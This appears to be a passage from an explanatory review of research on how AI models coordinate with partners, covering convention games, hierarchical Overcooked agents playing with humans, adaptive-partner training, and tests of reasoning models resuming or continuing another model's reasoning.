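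It can help when partners draw the same conclusion from the same words. In a game of hints and guesses that depends on such shared associations, language models scored as well as human players and used the same strategies. In another game, players could match by all choosing a lever that paid slightly more than the rest or by all choosing one marked with a big red arrow. But when models wrote programs to play this game, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

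Hayler and colleagues improved the results by giving both players the same short instruction to avoid any plan that relied on an arbitrary convention. The models then consistently removed the barrier and scored 5. Across all nine games, the instruction reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games that gave the players time to develop a code, it made them too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option.

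The conventions in R1's prompt described what its partner would do, while this instruction states what neither player can assume. It works best if both players have read it, and a designer can arrange that more easily for two programs than for a program and a stranger.

### Speed matters in Overcooked

Unlike Hanabi, Overcooked is played in real time, and a player has to act about three times a second. A language model that takes five seconds to answer misses about 15 moves. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this delay by dividing the work between a large model, a small one and a script.

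The large model, GPT-3.5, interpreted the human partner's requests and replied to their messages. If a person asked for chopped tomatoes and later said "one more", it had to infer that they meant another chopped tomato. The small model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, chose the next task, such as chopping lettuce, and the script then controlled each step and action. While the large model was still interpreting a request, the small one acted on the person's original words, so the cook didn't have to stand still.

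The small model could follow a clear request but often chose poor tasks on its own. The agent therefore chose the task *a* with the highest value of

log *P*(*a*) + *αV*(*a*)

where *P* is the probability the small model gave the task and *V* is a value for its usefulness that the researchers set by hand. The weight *α* was smaller while a request was outstanding, so the agent then gave more weight to what the person had asked for. Some of the agent's skill thus came from its designers' knowledge of the game and not from a general language model.

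Each comparison agent lacked one part of the design, such as the small model or the large one. Liu and colleagues report that people scored about 50% higher with the full agent than with the others and liked it best. The full agent also responded about ten times as fast as its nearest competitor. So in a fast game, the more capable model was a worse partner alone than when combined with a weaker, faster one. The study used models from 2023 and did not compare the agent with a partner such as Fictitious Co-Play.

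Several later projects tested language models in Overcooked without human players. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that estimates how deeply its partner reasons about others. When paired with a planning program or an agent from population-based training, it usually estimated that its partner did not reason about others, and it scored higher than the other agents compared. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) has a language model write two decision trees, one to predict the partner and one to choose the agent's own actions. Its test partners include self-play agents and a model trained to imitate human play.

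A model can score well on an Overcooked test without being a good partner. In *DuoCook* (2026), one model controls both cooks, and the game pauses while the model chooses its next actions. Five models that can process images completed between 7.5% and 35% of the orders on 20 maps. They had trouble with the cooking tasks even without an independent partner to understand.

In *NestRL*, a study with people, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) instead used small agents trained for the game. They designed a kitchen in which both cooks must choose the same one of three recipes without talking. They first trained a group of cooks to adapt to partners with fixed habits, then stopped training this group and used it to train the final agent. The final agent therefore practised with partners that adapted to what it did, unlike Carroll and colleagues' clone.

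The final agent learned to take the lead, committing to a recipe before its partner in about 80% of games with unfamiliar adaptive programs. Twenty-five people then each played ten games with it and ten with another adaptive agent. They delivered the dish in 79.6% of games with the final agent and 52.0% with the other (*p* = .024). Success with the final agent also rose over each round of five games. This is good evidence for training with partners that adapt, but the people did not play with a language model, so it doesn't show whether they would do better with this agent or a language model.

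### Continuing another model's reasoning

The closest parallel to tag-team chess is a task in which one model starts solving a problem and another must continue. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested how well 15 reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters handled such handovers in mathematics and coding. They inserted text into a model's reasoning, let the model continue from there, and checked its final answer.

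One test measured *recoverability*, the ability to resume correct reasoning after a distraction. The researchers took problems a model could solve and interrupted its reasoning with part of its own solution to a different problem. If the model carried on from the inserted text, its answer would be wrong.

After the interruption, the 15 models solved an average of 74.9% of the mathematics problems that all of them had solved in every attempt. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest ordinary mathematics score, 82.6%, but recovered in only 33.4% of cases. Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9% and recovered in 98.4% of cases.

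The other test measured *guidability*, the ability to use a good start. It used problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts. A stronger model supplied the first 20% to 80% of its own reasoning, and the weaker one had to finish the solution. This is similar to a chess junior taking over from Leela, since the stronger model had not written its reasoning for the weaker one to continue.

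The published scores can be used to calculate the rank correlation between each ability and ordinary performance. A correlation of 1 means that both measures put the models in the same order, and −1 means that the orders are reversed.

| Ability | Subject | Number of models | Rank correlation with ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering from a distraction | Mathematics | 15 | −0.21 |
| Recovering from a distraction | Coding | 14 | −0.40 |
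| Using a good start | Mathematics | 10 | 0.81 |
| Using a good start | Coding | 7 | 0.54 |

Stronger models were no better at recovering from a distraction and may have been worse, but with so few models, neither negative correlation is clearly different from zero. In mathematics, however, they were clearly better at using a good start. The strongest models are missing from the guidability results because they had too few unsolved problems left.

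Even the best guidability result in mathematics was only 9.2% on the problems that all the models found hard. On problems chosen separately for each model, the average was 26.7%, but 18.6% of the partial solutions already contained the correct answer. Some models rejected that answer and gave a wrong one. Weaker models trained on a strong model's examples gained no more from good partial solutions by that model than from those by other strong models.

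The recoverability test is a harsh and rather artificial model of a weak partner, because a real partner might make mistakes but would usually be working on the same problem. For most models, the main difficulty was losing track of the question. Models often begin by restating it, and when Li and Goyal kept that opening paragraph before the interruption, 13 of the 15 models recovered in more than 83.5% of cases. The other two, including AM-Thinking-32B, improved but stayed below 60%. A designer could keep models from losing track of the question by repeating it at each handover.

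Differences in training explain some of the remaining weakness. Li and Goyal trained small models on solutions written by three strong models. The models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's solutions recovered less often than the others, although they did about equally well on ordinary problems. All the solutions had correct answers, so the weakness must have come from something other than wrong answers, perhaps the style of reasoning.

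Further training by reinforcement learning removed this disadvantage. It raised recoverability by 15 to 29 percentage points, but ordinary scores by only 5 to 8. Li and Goyal suspect this is because the models now learned from their own failed attempts as well as successful examples. Varied starting positions may have helped Overcooked agents for a similar reason.
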